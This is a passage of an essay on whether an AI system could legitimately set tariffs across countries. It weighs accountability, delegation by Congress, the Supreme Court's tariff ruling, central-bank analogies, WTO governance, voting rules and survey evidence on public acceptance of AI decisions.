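In 2018 a chatbot called Alisa ran symbolically against Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency, and developers in New Zealand with similar ambitions built one called SAM. Lechterman thought such projects underestimated the job, which includes negotiating compromises, managing staff, sitting on committees and meeting people who have problems. He thought no chatbot could do all this without human supervision, though a more advanced agent might. This is a weak defence of politicians, because it depends on what AI cannot do yet. In the budget experiment described earlier, AI agents were already arguing and bargaining on behalf of hundreds of people.

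Even a machine as skilled as any politician would need the backing of voters to have the same influence as an elected representative. It could interview every steelworker in a district and report their views more fully than a member of parliament who met forty of them. If it told the treaty body that "we in the mill towns" had suffered enough, it would only be imitating membership, since it has never lived in one. Many politicians have never lived in one either, but ministers listen to the member for a mill town because the town's voters elected that member and could help to bring down the government.

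A machine could probably exercise judgement in Burke's sense, weighing reasons and sometimes telling people they are wrong, perhaps with more knowledge and less vanity than he had. But when a question has no correct answer, such as how much a lost job should count, judgement also involves taking a side. Burke's voters could tell which side he had taken and hold it against him.

Machines can already help a great deal with bargaining by searching thousands of possible deals for one that every party prefers to no deal. But a tariff machine controls only tariffs. A member of parliament might accept a lower steel tariff in return for a retraining college, a new railway line or a promise about pensions, and such concessions often make a painful tariff cut bearable. The machine could offer them only if the treaty also gave it control over colleges, railways and pensions, and then it would be running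 the government.

### Who answers for a bad tariff?

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to others, who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. If the machine cut the tariff on steel pipe based on a forecast that turned out to be wrong, and three mills closed, the steelworkers would want someone to justify the decision and face the consequences.

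They could question the machine for as long as they liked, though its explanation might not match its calculation. They could also say it had made a mistake. Blaming it is harder, because blame is partly a demand that someone recognise a wrong and care about it, and a program that adjusts tariffs to maximise a formula cannot do this. A chatbot could produce a moving apology, but unless it cares about the mills, the apology is an imitation. Likewise, switching the system off would prevent further mistakes, but it would punish the system only if the system had something to lose.

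The threat of dismissal affects how politicians behave while they are still in office. In November 2026, after heavy election losses that centred on rising costs, many Republicans said they were open to reconsidering some of President Trump's tariffs, according to PBS News' *Republicans rethink tariffs, giving Democrats an opening to challenge Trump* (2026). Voters had removed some politicians, which made the rest afraid of losing too. A machine looks easier to dismiss than a president, since a treaty body could replace it overnight and it would have no party to defend it. Designers could imitate the effect of the threat by training the machine to win votes, as DeepMind's researchers did in the investment game, but they would then be deciding how much weight to give votes compared with everything else.

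The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) described a "responsibility gap" that opens when a machine learns to behave in ways its makers could not have predicted. The mills closed even though the engineers built what the treaty body ordered, the treaty body tested it properly, and the ministers reasonably relied on the tests.

Responsibility can still pass to the officials who adopt a machine, because people in public office often answer for things they did not do themselves. In 1954 Sir Thomas Dugdale, Britain's agriculture minister, resigned after an inquiry criticised his civil servants' handling of some farmland. Albania's Constitutional Court took a similar view of officials who use Diella.

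Such responsibility is fair only if the minister has some control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely influence, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Rymon, drawing on legal scholars, adds that people who supervise machines tend to approve whatever the machines produce and gradually lose the skill to do the job themselves. They may also invent justifications for decisions they do not understand.

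So the minister should answer for what a minister can control, such as supporting the formula, keeping the machine in use after bad forecasts, and failing to suspend a rate when the warning signs were plain. This is less than a trade minister answers for today, but it is enough for voters to act on. This accountability would work less well if thirty ministers shared the power to suspend a rate, because each could blame the others. A treaty could reduce this problem by letting each government suspend rates for its own country and by publishing how each government voted on the formula.

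Politicians may like having a machine to blame. Deluca (2026), in *Congress Voted to Expand Presidential Tariff Power*, argues that for years members of Congress could honestly blame the president for the country's tariff troubles. Deluca thinks Congress lost this excuse in September 2026, when it passed a Russia sanctions bill that gave the president new tariff powers.

### How Congress gave tariffs away

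Congress was giving away its power over tariffs long before 2026. After the trade war that followed Smoot-Hawley, it passed the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, which let presidents negotiate tariff cuts of up to 50% with other countries. Frieden and Lake explain that Congress did this because a president answers to the whole country, including the shoppers and importers who pay for tariffs, while a member of Congress answers to one district and its industries. American presidents did much to lower average tariffs among the countries in the postwar trade system, which fell from about 22% in 1947 to about 4% in 1994.

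This is good evidence that elected legislators can improve trade policy by handing over some of their power. But Congress assumed that presidents would favour freer trade than it did, which was true only until voters elected one who did not. A treaty's members could make the same mistake if they tested one version of a tariff-setting machine and gave later versions the same powers without testing them.

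In 1974 Congress created what became known as fast-track authority. Under it, Congress tells the president what to seek in trade negotiations and promises to vote on the finished agreement by a deadline, without amending it. Foreign governments might otherwise hold back their best offers, knowing that Congress could rewrite the deal. The version passed in 2015 expired in 2021.

Fast-track resembles a tariff case in which the machine drafts all the rates and legislators approve or reject them as a package. Like the minister with eight thousand tariff rates, legislators will rarely reject the whole package over one duty. Fast-track partly makes up for this by having Congress set the objectives and consult the negotiators earlier in the process.

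Other laws let presidents impose tariffs by themselves. MLT Aikins' *Who Holds The Power?* (2026) lists six that might do so, three of which require an investigation first. One allows a tariff of at most 15%, and only for 150 days unless Congress extends it. Another applies when rising imports seriously injure an American industry, and an independent commission must hold public hearings and report before the president can act.

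### What the Supreme Court decided

The sixth law on that list, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, has no such limits and does not mention tariffs. It allows the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency, and President Trump relied on it for the "reciprocal" tariffs of April 2025. The rate on Chinese goods rose from 34% to 84% in less than a week, and to 125% the next day.

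In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine justices held that the law does not authorise tariffs. They reasoned that a tariff is a tax and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. When Congress delegates its tariff power, it does so explicitly and with careful limits. The government could not name any law in which the power to "regulate" something included the power to tax it.

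Three of the six, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, also thought courts should not read a vague phrase as handing over a power of such enormous economic importance. The other three reached the same result from the ordinary meaning of the law and saw no need for this principle.

The justices claimed no special competence in economics and did not consider whether the tariffs were wise. They decided only who had the right to impose them, which is a question of legitimacy rather than of good results. They would have ruled the same way if the best optimiser in the world had set the rates.

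But the ruling does not require legislators to set every tariff themselves. Congress could give the president broad tariff powers if it did so clearly, though the ruling does not settle how broad they could be. In a 1928 case closer to the tariff machine, the Court upheld a law that required the president to work out what goods cost to produce in America and abroad, and to set tariffs that made up the difference. Congress had in effect written an objective function and left the calculation to the president. The objective was strange because differences in cost are a large part of the reason to trade.

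Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, ended his separate opinion with a general defence of legislatures. Making laws is slow, he wrote, but "deliberation tempers impulse, and compromise hammers disagreements into workable solutions". He added that laws that need broad support tend to last, so people can plan around them. The Chinese tariff that nearly quadrupled within days is a good example of what he feared. But Smoot-Hawley went through committees, amendments and votes in both chambers, and nearly every industry got its tariff through compromise. Legislatures can deliberate badly, so Gorsuch's argument depends on their doing it reasonably well most of the time.

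In practice, the ruling did not return control of tariffs to Congress. Chatham House reports that Trump quickly used a different law to impose a 10% tariff for 150 days. The Rio Times' *Can a Democratic Congress Limit Trump's Tariffs?* reports that when that tariff expired in July, the government used another law to set duties of 10% or 12.5% on 60 economies, without a new vote in Congress. Voters gave the Democrats both chambers in November, but that may not be enough to remove the tariffs. Legal 500's *Post-Election Trade Outlook* (2026) forecasts that the party will fall short of the majorities it would need to override a presidential veto and take the powers back.

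### Could a tariff machine be like a central bank?

Defenders of machine decision-making can point to central banks as a successful case of government by unelected experts. In many democracies, elected politicians set the central bank's goal, usually low inflation, and let the bank set interest rates. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* describes this as independence over instruments but not goals.

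Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, asks when such an arrangement is legitimate. Expertise is necessary but not enough, because experts could advise politicians publicly and leave the decision to them. A stronger case for delegating the decision is that some policies work only if people trust a promise that politicians have strong motives to break. A government that promises low inflation will be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. Firms expect this and raise their prices in advance. A central banker whose reputation depends on keeping inflation low is easier to believe.

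But politicians are tempted to break promises in most areas of policy, so Tucker adds further conditions. The table applies the main ones to interest rates and the tariff case.

| Condition | Interest rates | Tariff machine |
|---|---|---|
| The public broadly agrees on the purpose | Mostly | No |
| Politicians struggle to keep their promises | Yes | Yes |
| No major choices about distribution or basic values | Mostly | No |
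| Legislators set a clear goal and can monitor it | Yes | Only with an agreed formula |
| The decision-maker publishes its principles and reasons | Yes | Possible |
| Courts can review its decisions | Yes | Possible |

A machine is well suited to carrying out commitments. Governments that want low tariffs but cannot trust one another, as in the simulated trade war, have reason to let a machine set their tariff rates. A government that cannot trust itself to control inflation has much the same reason to delegate monetary policy.

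Distribution is the main obstacle to letting a machine set tariffs. The machine would set thousands of rates, each favouring particular industries and towns over others. A rise in interest rates also hurts people with mortgages and helps people with savings, but a central bank that sets one rate to meet an inflation target does not choose which households should gain. Tariffs are taxes, and Tucker gives tax, along with social security, as an example of what legislators should keep for themselves.

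One reply is that legislators would make these choices when they wrote the formula, and the machine would only carry them out. This strongest argument for treating the machine like a central bank would work if legislators understood what they were choosing. But as the example with three groups showed, they could hardly judge a formula without also judging the rates it produced.

Representatives might also choose a vague formula on purpose, to avoid an argument. *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book in The American Interest, discusses an agency with conflicting goals whose winners and losers are very different. Delegation lets Congress pretend to have resolved such a conflict, but it only moves the conflict into the agency and damages the legitimacy of agencies that have better reasons to exist.

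A treaty could meet the remaining conditions more easily. The machine could publish its program and its reasons, and judges could check that it had followed the formula and treated importers fairly. Tucker also wants a committee to debate and vote on decisions, partly so that the public can see where its members disagree. The treaty body could run several rival models and publish all their rates, including the ones it did not adopt. But judges cannot make up for a missing public mandate. Tucker argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that courts cannot cure any democratic deficit in central banks or regulators.

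Even central banks do not meet the conditions perfectly, and a tariff machine would be in a worse position from the start. The economist Larry Summers told Tucker in 2017 that central banks' independence might no longer be justifiable in its existing form. Inflation was then too low, which much weakened the usual reason for keeping politicians away, and the banks were increasingly involved in decisions that normally belong to elected governments. The usual reason regained its force when inflation came back a few years later, but Summers's second concern does not depend on inflation.

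### Estimating effects instead of setting rates

A machine that only estimates what tariffs would do meets the same conditions much more easily. Nearly everyone agrees that the purpose of a forecast is to be accurate. Legislators can monitor the machine by comparing last year's forecast with what happened, and they still decide whether the jobs a tariff saves are worth the higher prices. Because a government might want to hide bad news, there is also a good reason to protect the forecasters from ministers, as many countries protect their statistics offices.

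Estimates involve value judgments, because someone has to decide whether to report effects for whole countries or for single towns, and over one year or ten. People can also bend an estimate to suit a policy, but outsiders can challenge it with evidence, as an economist did with the April 2025 formula. Evidence of this kind could not show that a formula had given the wrong weight to a steelworker's job.

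In his opinion in the tariff case, Gorsuch recalls that early American legislators took seriously the difference between advising on tariffs and setting them. The first tariff law specified 10 cents a bushel for malt, one cent for brown sugar and three cents for loaf sugar, and Congress debated every detail. When Congress needed more money for the army in 1792, the House of Representatives argued over whether the Constitution allowed it to ask Alexander Hamilton, the treasury secretary, for advice on raising revenue. The House did ask him, and Congress then passed most of the tariff changes he recommended.

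## Who would have to agree before a machine could decide for the world?

Congress could ask for Hamilton's advice and then vote on it because Americans already had a legislature entitled to set their tariffs. The world has no such legislature. A machine that set tariffs for many countries would replace some mixture of treaties, powerful governments and expert bodies, so it makes sense to compare the machine with those rather than with an ideal world democracy.

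### How countries settle tariffs now

The WTO decides by consensus, so any one of its 166 members can stop a decision. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that members had agreed since 1998 not to charge customs duties on software, e-books and other electronic transmissions. That agreement lapsed in March 2026 because they could not all agree to renew it, and by May, 60 of them had turned to a separate agreement among themselves. WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026) reports that the organisation's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told members on 30 November that no negotiating area had returned to substantive negotiations.

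WTO agreements mostly cap tariffs and let each government choose its own rate below the cap. A machine that chose the actual rates would have more power over tariffs than the WTO has ever had. The nearest precedent is the European Union, whose 27 members charge a common set of tariffs on goods from outside.

Powerful governments can also act alone. In July 2026 the United States imposed two extra duties on Brazilian goods, of 25% and 12.5%. Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026) reports that about a sixth of Brazil's exports to the United States, worth $6.6 billion, now face both. Brazil asked the WTO to set up a panel to judge the duties, but the United States blocked the request on 24 November. It can do that only once, so the panel will go ahead if Brazil asks again. But the WTO's appeal court has no judges, so a country that loses before a panel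 can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

Brazilian exporters have no vote in the United States. If they also had no vote over a machine that set tariffs, that would be a fault in the machine, but they would be no worse off in this respect than they are now.

### Democracy beyond the state

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". Citizens of democratic countries already struggle to control their own governments' foreign policy. Dahl saw no reason to expect them to do better with a body they share with dozens of other countries. He thought some of these bodies may be worth keeping anyway, but he wanted people to take the loss of democracy into account.

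In *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, Moravcsik (2004) replies that critics of international bodies compare them with a kind of democracy that exists nowhere. Real democracies hand many decisions to courts, central banks and regulators. He thinks an international body deserves the benefit of the doubt if it does about as well as the national arrangements it replaces, and he finds that the EU passes this test. Voters control the EU through their national governments, and when he wrote, its ordinary laws needed at least 70% of the ministers' weighted votes.

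Moravcsik suggests that distance from voters can make trade policy more representative. Steelmakers will lobby hard for a tariff that benefits them greatly, while the millions of car buyers who each lose a little will hardly notice. International trade rules help a government resist the steelmakers on the car buyers' behalf.

Someone could claim the same advantage for a tariff machine, but Moravcsik's defence doesn't transfer easily to the whole world. He says it depends on national governments that are influential, democratic and technically competent, and many are not. He also thinks Europeans give the EU little attention because it deals with subjects, such as trade, that few of them care about. That was a reasonable description of trade in 2004, but American voters have since shown that they care a good deal about how tariffs affect prices.

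In *The Problem of global justice* (2005), the philosopher Thomas Nagel doubts that the usual standards of justice apply to bodies such as the WTO. He argues that people can demand fair shares from one another only if they live under a common sovereign power that acts in their name. No individual has authorised the WTO in this way, so he sees relations between countries as a matter of bargaining and humanitarian concern. *Justice, authority, and the world order* (2009) accepts for the sake of argument that justice depends on political authority, but argues that such bodies now have enough authority for justice to apply to them.

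This reply would be much stronger against a machine that set tariffs. A government that loses out in a trade negotiation has still agreed to a deal, whereas the machine would set the rates without bargaining. If the reply is right, the machine would have to do more than leave everyone better off than they would be in a trade war, because a mill town could also demand a fair share of the gains.

Nagel also observes that political power has usually come before legitimacy, and expects the same of world institutions. This is weak support for installing the machine now and making it democratic later. Kings conceded power to parliaments partly because they needed their subjects' taxes and soldiers, but a tariff machine would need very little from the people it governed, so they would have less to bargain with.

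### A standard for imperfect institutions

Buchanan and Keohane look for a test of legitimacy that is stricter than the consent of governments and more realistic than world democracy. A dictatorship cannot pass on a right to rule that it does not have. Poor democracies have no real choice but to join the WTO, so their consent is not fully voluntary. Yet requiring every state to consent would give tyrannies a veto. World democracy would require a public that regularly discusses common problems across borders, and no such public exists.

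Buchanan and Keohane propose several conditions instead, and think an institution's claim to rule is stronger the more of them it meets. One is the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. A treaty that governments ratified only once would not meet this condition for long. The members of the tariff treaty could meet it by voting every few years on whether to keep the machine. Buchanan and Keohane do not require every democracy to agree, so the treaty could continue even if a few refused.

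An institution must also be minimally acceptable morally, meaning that it must not persistently violate the least controversial human rights, such as the right to subsistence. A machine that maximised total income could fail this test. It might open a poor country to cheap grain because city dwellers would gain more than subsistence farmers would lose. Designers could forbid any tariff level that would push farmers below a minimum income, but the rule would depend on accurate forecasts, and somebody would have to visit the farms to check what farmers actually earned.

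Under the condition of comparative benefit, a machine's legitimacy depends partly on whether a feasible alternative would do significantly better. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, most of the gain from a common planner came from avoiding a trade war. If governments could avoid one by negotiating, there would be little reason to let a machine decide. The case for the machine grows stronger the longer the talks in Geneva remain deadlocked.

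The machine should do best on integrity, which requires an institution to follow its own rules and pursue the goals it professes. In the 1990s the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, relaxed its conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. An optimiser makes no such exceptions unless somebody writes them into the formula. But integrity is a property of the whole institution. If ministers suspended a tariff whenever a large member complained but never for a small one, the treaty would lack integrity even if its software always followed the rules.

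Openness to revision is much harder. Outsiders must be able to challenge an institution's goals and whom it answers to, as well as its performance. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. Likewise, the tariff machine could have an excellent record of raising incomes, confirmed by the governments that chose that goal, while farmers who thought the goal was wrong had nowhere to complain.

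Outsiders therefore need information, and independent groups that can interpret it. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, in which case buyers should assume the worst. Outsiders would have reason to assume the same about a treaty body that kept its program secret.

A tariff machine with published code, regular votes and a procedure for reopening the formula could meet most of these conditions. That might still not be enough, because Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for institutions with far narrower powers than a government's, and offered it only "for the time being". A tariff is a tax, and taxing people is one of the main things governments do.

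### Who is entitled to a say?

Saying that "the people" should control the formula leaves open which people. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, while the all-subjected principle limits that say to those who have to obey the decision.

Suppose the machine raises country A's tariff on steel from 4% to 10%. A has 50 million people. About 3,000 of them run firms that import steel, and 80,000 make steel or cars. The imported steel comes from 40,000 workers in country B, which belongs to the treaty, and 25,000 in country C, which does not. Another 200 million people live in countries that buy A's cars. With these invented numbers, the two principles give very different electorates, depending on how strictly one reads them.

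| Who gets a say | Number of people | Of whom outside A |
|---|---|---|
| Subjected, strictly: importers who must pay the duty | 3,000 | 0 |
| Subjected, loosely: everyone under A's customs law | 50 million | 0 |
| Affected, strictly: workers whose jobs are at stake | 145,000 | 65,000 |
| Affected, loosely: anyone who may pay a different price for a car | About 250 million | About 200 million |

The all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, explains why it seems wrong for a country to ruin a foreign industry without hearing from anyone in it. But the principle is hard to apply, because we can't tell who a decision will affect until we know which options are being considered, and choosing those options is itself a decision. Robert Goodin concluded that, taken literally, the principle would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly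 everything.

A machine's predictions of who will gain and lose might be of limited help, because they would depend on its economic model. DL-opt assumes that laid-off workers find new jobs at once, so it would predict that no steelworker loses much.

The all-subjected principle is easier to apply. Under it, B's steelworkers have no claim to a say when A sets its own tariff, because they do not live under A's law. Once A and B adopt a common formula, everyone in both countries lives under it, so B's steelworkers gain a claim. That is a point in favour of a shared machine over tariffs that each country sets alone. C's workers still have no claim, although they may lose their jobs too. A sensible compromise would give people in the member countries votes on the formula, and give outsiders whose livelihoods depend on it a right to a hearing.

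### One vote per state or one vote per person

The members would also need a rule for counting their votes. *A comment on Dahl's skepticism* notes that the members of international organisations often differ vastly in population and usually include some undemocratic governments. Liechtenstein and India, for example, are both members of the WTO. If each had one vote, a resident of Liechtenstein would have more than 35,000 times as much voting power as a resident of India. If each country instead had one vote per resident, seven countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) could outvote the rest of the world, and China's government would cast 1.4 billion votes on behalf of people who never elected it.

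In a treaty with five members, whose populations are 500, 60, 20, 15 and 5 million, one vote per state would let the three smallest impose a formula on everyone else, though they contain less than 7% of the people. The largest member would always win if each person had one vote. The EU combines the two methods for most of its laws, which need the support of 55% of member states containing 65% of the population. Under that rule, the largest member of the treaty would need two allies to pass anything. This would be fairer than either simple rule, but the largest member could still veto anything the others proposed.

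Countries differ in how much a decision affects them, as well as in population. A cotton tariff matters far more to a country that depends on cotton exports than to one that grows no cotton. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, discusses Thomas Christiano's view that equal votes are unfair when stakes are unequal. One reply is that countries with more at stake will put more effort into the negotiations. Lefkowitz answers that effort matters less than who has the authority to decide. Christiano prefers treaties that states negotiate fairly and join voluntarily, and Lefkowitz thinks the real advantage of this arrangement is that states are free to stay out. That freedom is worth much less to a poor country that cannot afford to stay out, as Buchanan and Keohane observed of the WTO.

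A fair vote can also produce an unfair formula. Suppose the treaty gave every country one vote, and its members then chose to weight countries by income, as Wang and colleagues' planner did, because the formula looked technical. The formula would give rich countries back the influence they had given up by accepting equal votes.

### Rodrik's trilemma

The economist Dani Rodrik gives a more general reason to expect world economic rules and democracy to clash. He argues that countries can have any two of deep economic integration, national self-government and democracy, but not all three. Deep integration means removing whatever makes trade between countries costlier than trade within them, including differences in food standards, subsidies and patents. Countries that want deep integration but remain separate states have to follow the rules that world markets require, whatever their voters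 prefer. Countries that want both deep integration and democracy have to move democracy to the world level. If each country's voters choose their own rules, the rules will differ and integration will stay limited.

*The Remaking of the Global Trading Order* (Dupont and Winkler, 2025) describes how trade policy moved from the last of these options towards the first. The 1947 trade agreement lowered barriers but left governments plenty of room to manage their own economies. From the 1980s, new agreements reached further into domestic policy and limited what governments could do for people who lost from trade. Dupont and Winkler think this helps to explain why the public has been slow to defend the old trade order, although they accept that technology and other changes did more than trade to increase inequality.

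Better optimisation could loosen the trilemma a little. Dupont and Winkler criticise trade agreements for imposing uniform rules on very different countries. One reason for uniform rules is that governments would take too long to negotiate thousands of exceptions. A machine could work them out quickly. If voters in one country care deeply about rice farming but little about anything else that tariffs affect, the machine could leave the rice tariff alone, lower the others, and calculate what the country's partners should get in return. This would protect what those voters care about while preserving most of the world's gains from trade.

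The conflict returns when voters want a tariff that the machine rejects. However much computing power the machine has, either the vote changes the tariff and other members can no longer rely on the machine's rates, or the machine's rate stands and the voters no longer govern themselves on that subject.

A critic of Rodrik could say that a democracy can bind itself and still govern itself, just as a person who signs a contract remains free. This is a good reply if voters understood the commitment and can withdraw from it. It makes the trilemma a matter of degree, and suggests that a machine that set tariffs would threaten self-government less if it controlled nothing else and let each country exempt a few products.

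### How the WTO lost its court of appeal

From 1995 the WTO had a seemingly solid system for enforcing trade rules. If one member accused another of breaking them, a panel of experts gave a ruling, and either side could appeal to a standing court of seven, the Appellate Body. Its rulings took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. But every member had to accept each new judge, so any one country could block an appointment.

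The United States did so, under presidents of both parties, until too few judges were left to hear a case. The EU dates the breakdown to 11 December 2019 in its *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026). Since then, countries that lose a case have been able to "appeal into the void", and the Mail & Guardian reports 25 such appeals.

At the meeting where the United States blocked Brazil's request, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies. This was the 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States argues that the judges had created rights and obligations that governments never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples. It also appealed to its sovereignty when it refused for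 the 90th time, Kanth reports in *WTO* (2025).

The American complaint has some merit. When a national court misreads a tariff law, the legislature can amend the law. At the WTO, an amendment needs very broad agreement, and the countries that benefit from the misreading have no reason to agree, so the judges' interpretation is close to final. A tariff machine would raise the same problem constantly. If the formula gave extra weight to "threatened workers", somebody would have to decide whether seasonal workers counted, and a treaty body that settled such questions by itself would be making policy that no government had approved.

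Okonjo-Iweala calls it a myth that the dispute system no longer functions. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases since the breakdown. Many losing countries choose not to appeal. Others have joined a temporary arrangement that sends appeals to arbitrators instead. WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports that the arrangement has 61 members and has resolved two appeals. So the rules still work between countries that want them to, but the United States has stayed out of the arrangement.

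The Appellate Body had the same written powers in 2020 as in 2010, but it could no longer use them because one member refused to approve new judges and the others could not appoint them without its consent. A tariff machine would be just as vulnerable, because it would need new data and software updates. If every update required unanimous approval, one government could block them all, and the machine would keep using outdated data until its rates became absurd. If a majority could approve updates, the outvoted members would have to obey a machine they had not accepted. The members could reduce the problem by letting a large majority approve updates and giving any country that objects time to leave.

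### The chain back to the voters

Erman and Furendal think that, besides the cooperation of governments, an institution needs an unbroken "chain of legitimacy" that connects citizens to parliaments, and parliaments to the bodies they empower to carry out policy. By this standard, the European Commission has a claim to propose rules for AI that Microsoft lacks, even if Microsoft's guidelines are equally good.

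In the tariff case, a steelworker votes for a member of parliament, and the parliament ratifies the treaty and supervises a minister. The minister helps to choose the formula at a conference, and the conference gives the machine to a treaty body. That body hires a company, whose engineers decide what to do about missing data. Every step might be perfectly legal, but Buchanan and Keohane warn that voters' influence can become merely nominal as such chains of delegation grow longer. Nobody votes for or against a minister because of how engineers fill gaps in customs records. In a country without free elections, citizens don't authorize even the first step.

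The chain therefore seems necessary but too weak by itself. Parliaments in the member countries would have to approve the formula itself, not just the treaty that mentions it, and be able to reverse their approval later. If a member country has no real parliament, its government's signature can bind that government but gives its people no reason to regard the machine as theirs.

Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, assume that legitimacy requires at least a minimum of democracy, and conclude that handing some kinds of decision to AI would damage it. Their later chapter, *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026), asks what should be under legitimate control, who should have a say, and how the rules should be made. It favours robust law over voluntary commitments, and warns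 that control by a few powerful states and companies could entrench global hierarchies. The chapter is about rules for AI, but it also applies to a machine that sets tariffs, because a company's promise to treat all countries fairly would not replace a treaty that the countries could enforce.

Their account is less clear about who belongs at the start of the chain, because they sometimes speak of the people a decision affects and sometimes of the people who must comply with it. For country A's steel tariff, this could determine whether C's workers are included.

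### Who would own the machine?

If an American or Chinese company built the machine and ran it in its own data centres, a finance minister in Ghana or Bolivia would have reasons to refuse it. The home government might order the company to cut off a country during a dispute, or to adjust the software quietly. Even without interference, other countries would come to depend on the company for updates and repairs. In an article on AI in the public administrations of the Global South, Duche-Pérez and colleagues warn that such technological dependency can lead to new forms of democratic exclusion, even where the systems are efficient.

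The machine might also work worse for poor countries. Furendal, in *Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, expects a few multinational companies to build most public-sector AI for a world market, while governments use it under very different laws and conditions. Local data are often incomplete or flawed, so the systems cannot easily learn from them.

An audit might miss this. Suppose the auditors require the machine's trade forecasts to be wrong by no more than 5% on average, with each country weighted by its trade. If the errors are 3% for countries with 95% of the trade and 30% for the poor countries with the rest, the average is 4.35%, and the machine passes. Whoever chose to weight the errors by trade decided that errors about poor countries hardly matter. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* draws attention to the bodies that write technical standards because they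 turn abstract values into requirements that people can measure and enforce.

Erman and Furendal's *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* argues that a company's good behaviour could help but could not take the public's place. AI companies have influence because of what they know and own. They can use it to support transparency and other democratic values, but they represent nobody, since nobody has authorised them to. Other private bodies have gained a public role through delegation. The Geneva Conventions, for example, give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law. The members of a treaty governing the machine could give an independent organisation a similar mandate to run or check it.

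Governments could also own the machine jointly. The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* calls for public ownership standards for systems that support global deliberation, because these systems could otherwise reinforce existing concentrations of power. Joint ownership of an optimiser like DL-opt would be cheap, since each government could keep its own copy, run it on a laptop and confirm that it got the same tariffs as everyone else. A large neural network that only a few companies could afford to train would be much harder to share, so poor countries would have good reason to prefer a simpler machine, even if it found slightly worse tariffs.

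### Help for countries with few negotiators

Poor countries might nevertheless have the most to gain from a neutral machine. The United States and the EU can send specialists on every product to a trade negotiation, while a small country may have a few diplomats who also cover health and human rights. Dupont and Winkler say that rich countries got most of what they wanted from the last successful round of world trade talks, which ended in 1994, and that developing countries gained little. They think small countries often do even worse in talks with a single large partner, which tends to push its own model agreement on them. A machine could examine a cotton tariff in West Africa as thoroughly as a car tariff in Germany, regardless of the size of each delegation.

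Much of this benefit doesn't require the machine to decide anything. A small country could use its own copy to work out what it would lose under a proposed deal, then find and propose a better one. It would be much better prepared than if it sent three diplomats who had to rely on the other side's figures, and it could still ignore the machine's advice.

But good analysis doesn't give a country the power to make others listen. Brazil's trade ministry calculated that the new American duties hit 23.1% of the country's exports to the United States, but the duties stayed. Weak countries most need a rule that strong ones have to follow. A machine that decided tariffs could provide one, but only as long as the strong countries chose to obey it.

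## Do people accept decisions made by AI?

Powerful governments would be more likely to obey a tariff machine if their own voters accepted it, but survey answers about such machines can look contradictory. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that collects public views on AI, runs a series of international surveys called Global Dialogues. In the 2026 round, 36.6% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Yet only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, so about nine in ten or more of those who thought AI could decide better did not choose to put it in charge. In addition, 65.8% of participants said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it were more accurate than people.

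These answers are compatible. A football fan can be sure that a retired striker would pick a better team than the national coach without thinking the striker has the right to pick it. Estlund made the same point when he distinguished being correct from having the authority to decide.

The 3.7% figure also depends on the other options offered. Asked how they would most like community decisions to be made, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide for themselves. Only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, so the objection was largely to letting anyone else decide. That makes sense for a community, where people can attend a meeting, but nobody can set eight thousand tariffs in meetings. The 65.8% figure is better evidence about tariffs, because it concerns rules for everyone and the question included the premise that AI was more accurate.

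Participants were much more willing to accept help from AI than to let it represent them or determine policy. For decisions about spending local taxes, 47.8% wanted help from an AI and 28.0% from a human. More than three-quarters said that an AI report on how a community decision would affect their household would encourage them to get involved. But only 26.6% would let an AI represent their arguments, and 9.5% would send one to a meeting in their place. While 38.0% would use AI to look for common ground whenever it might be useful, only 13.5% would base new policies or rules on what it found.

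At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should decide because humans, unlike AI, are affected by the decisions. The same argument would count against a minister who sets a steel tariff without giving foreign steelworkers a say, since the tariff affects them too.

The survey had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country, which is far too few to compare countries. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Two-thirds were under 35, and they were more urban and more comfortable online than most people. The organisation says the survey is not a representative opinion poll. Since younger people tend to be more open to AI in politics, a representative sample might reject rule by AI even more firmly.

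### Robots in parliament

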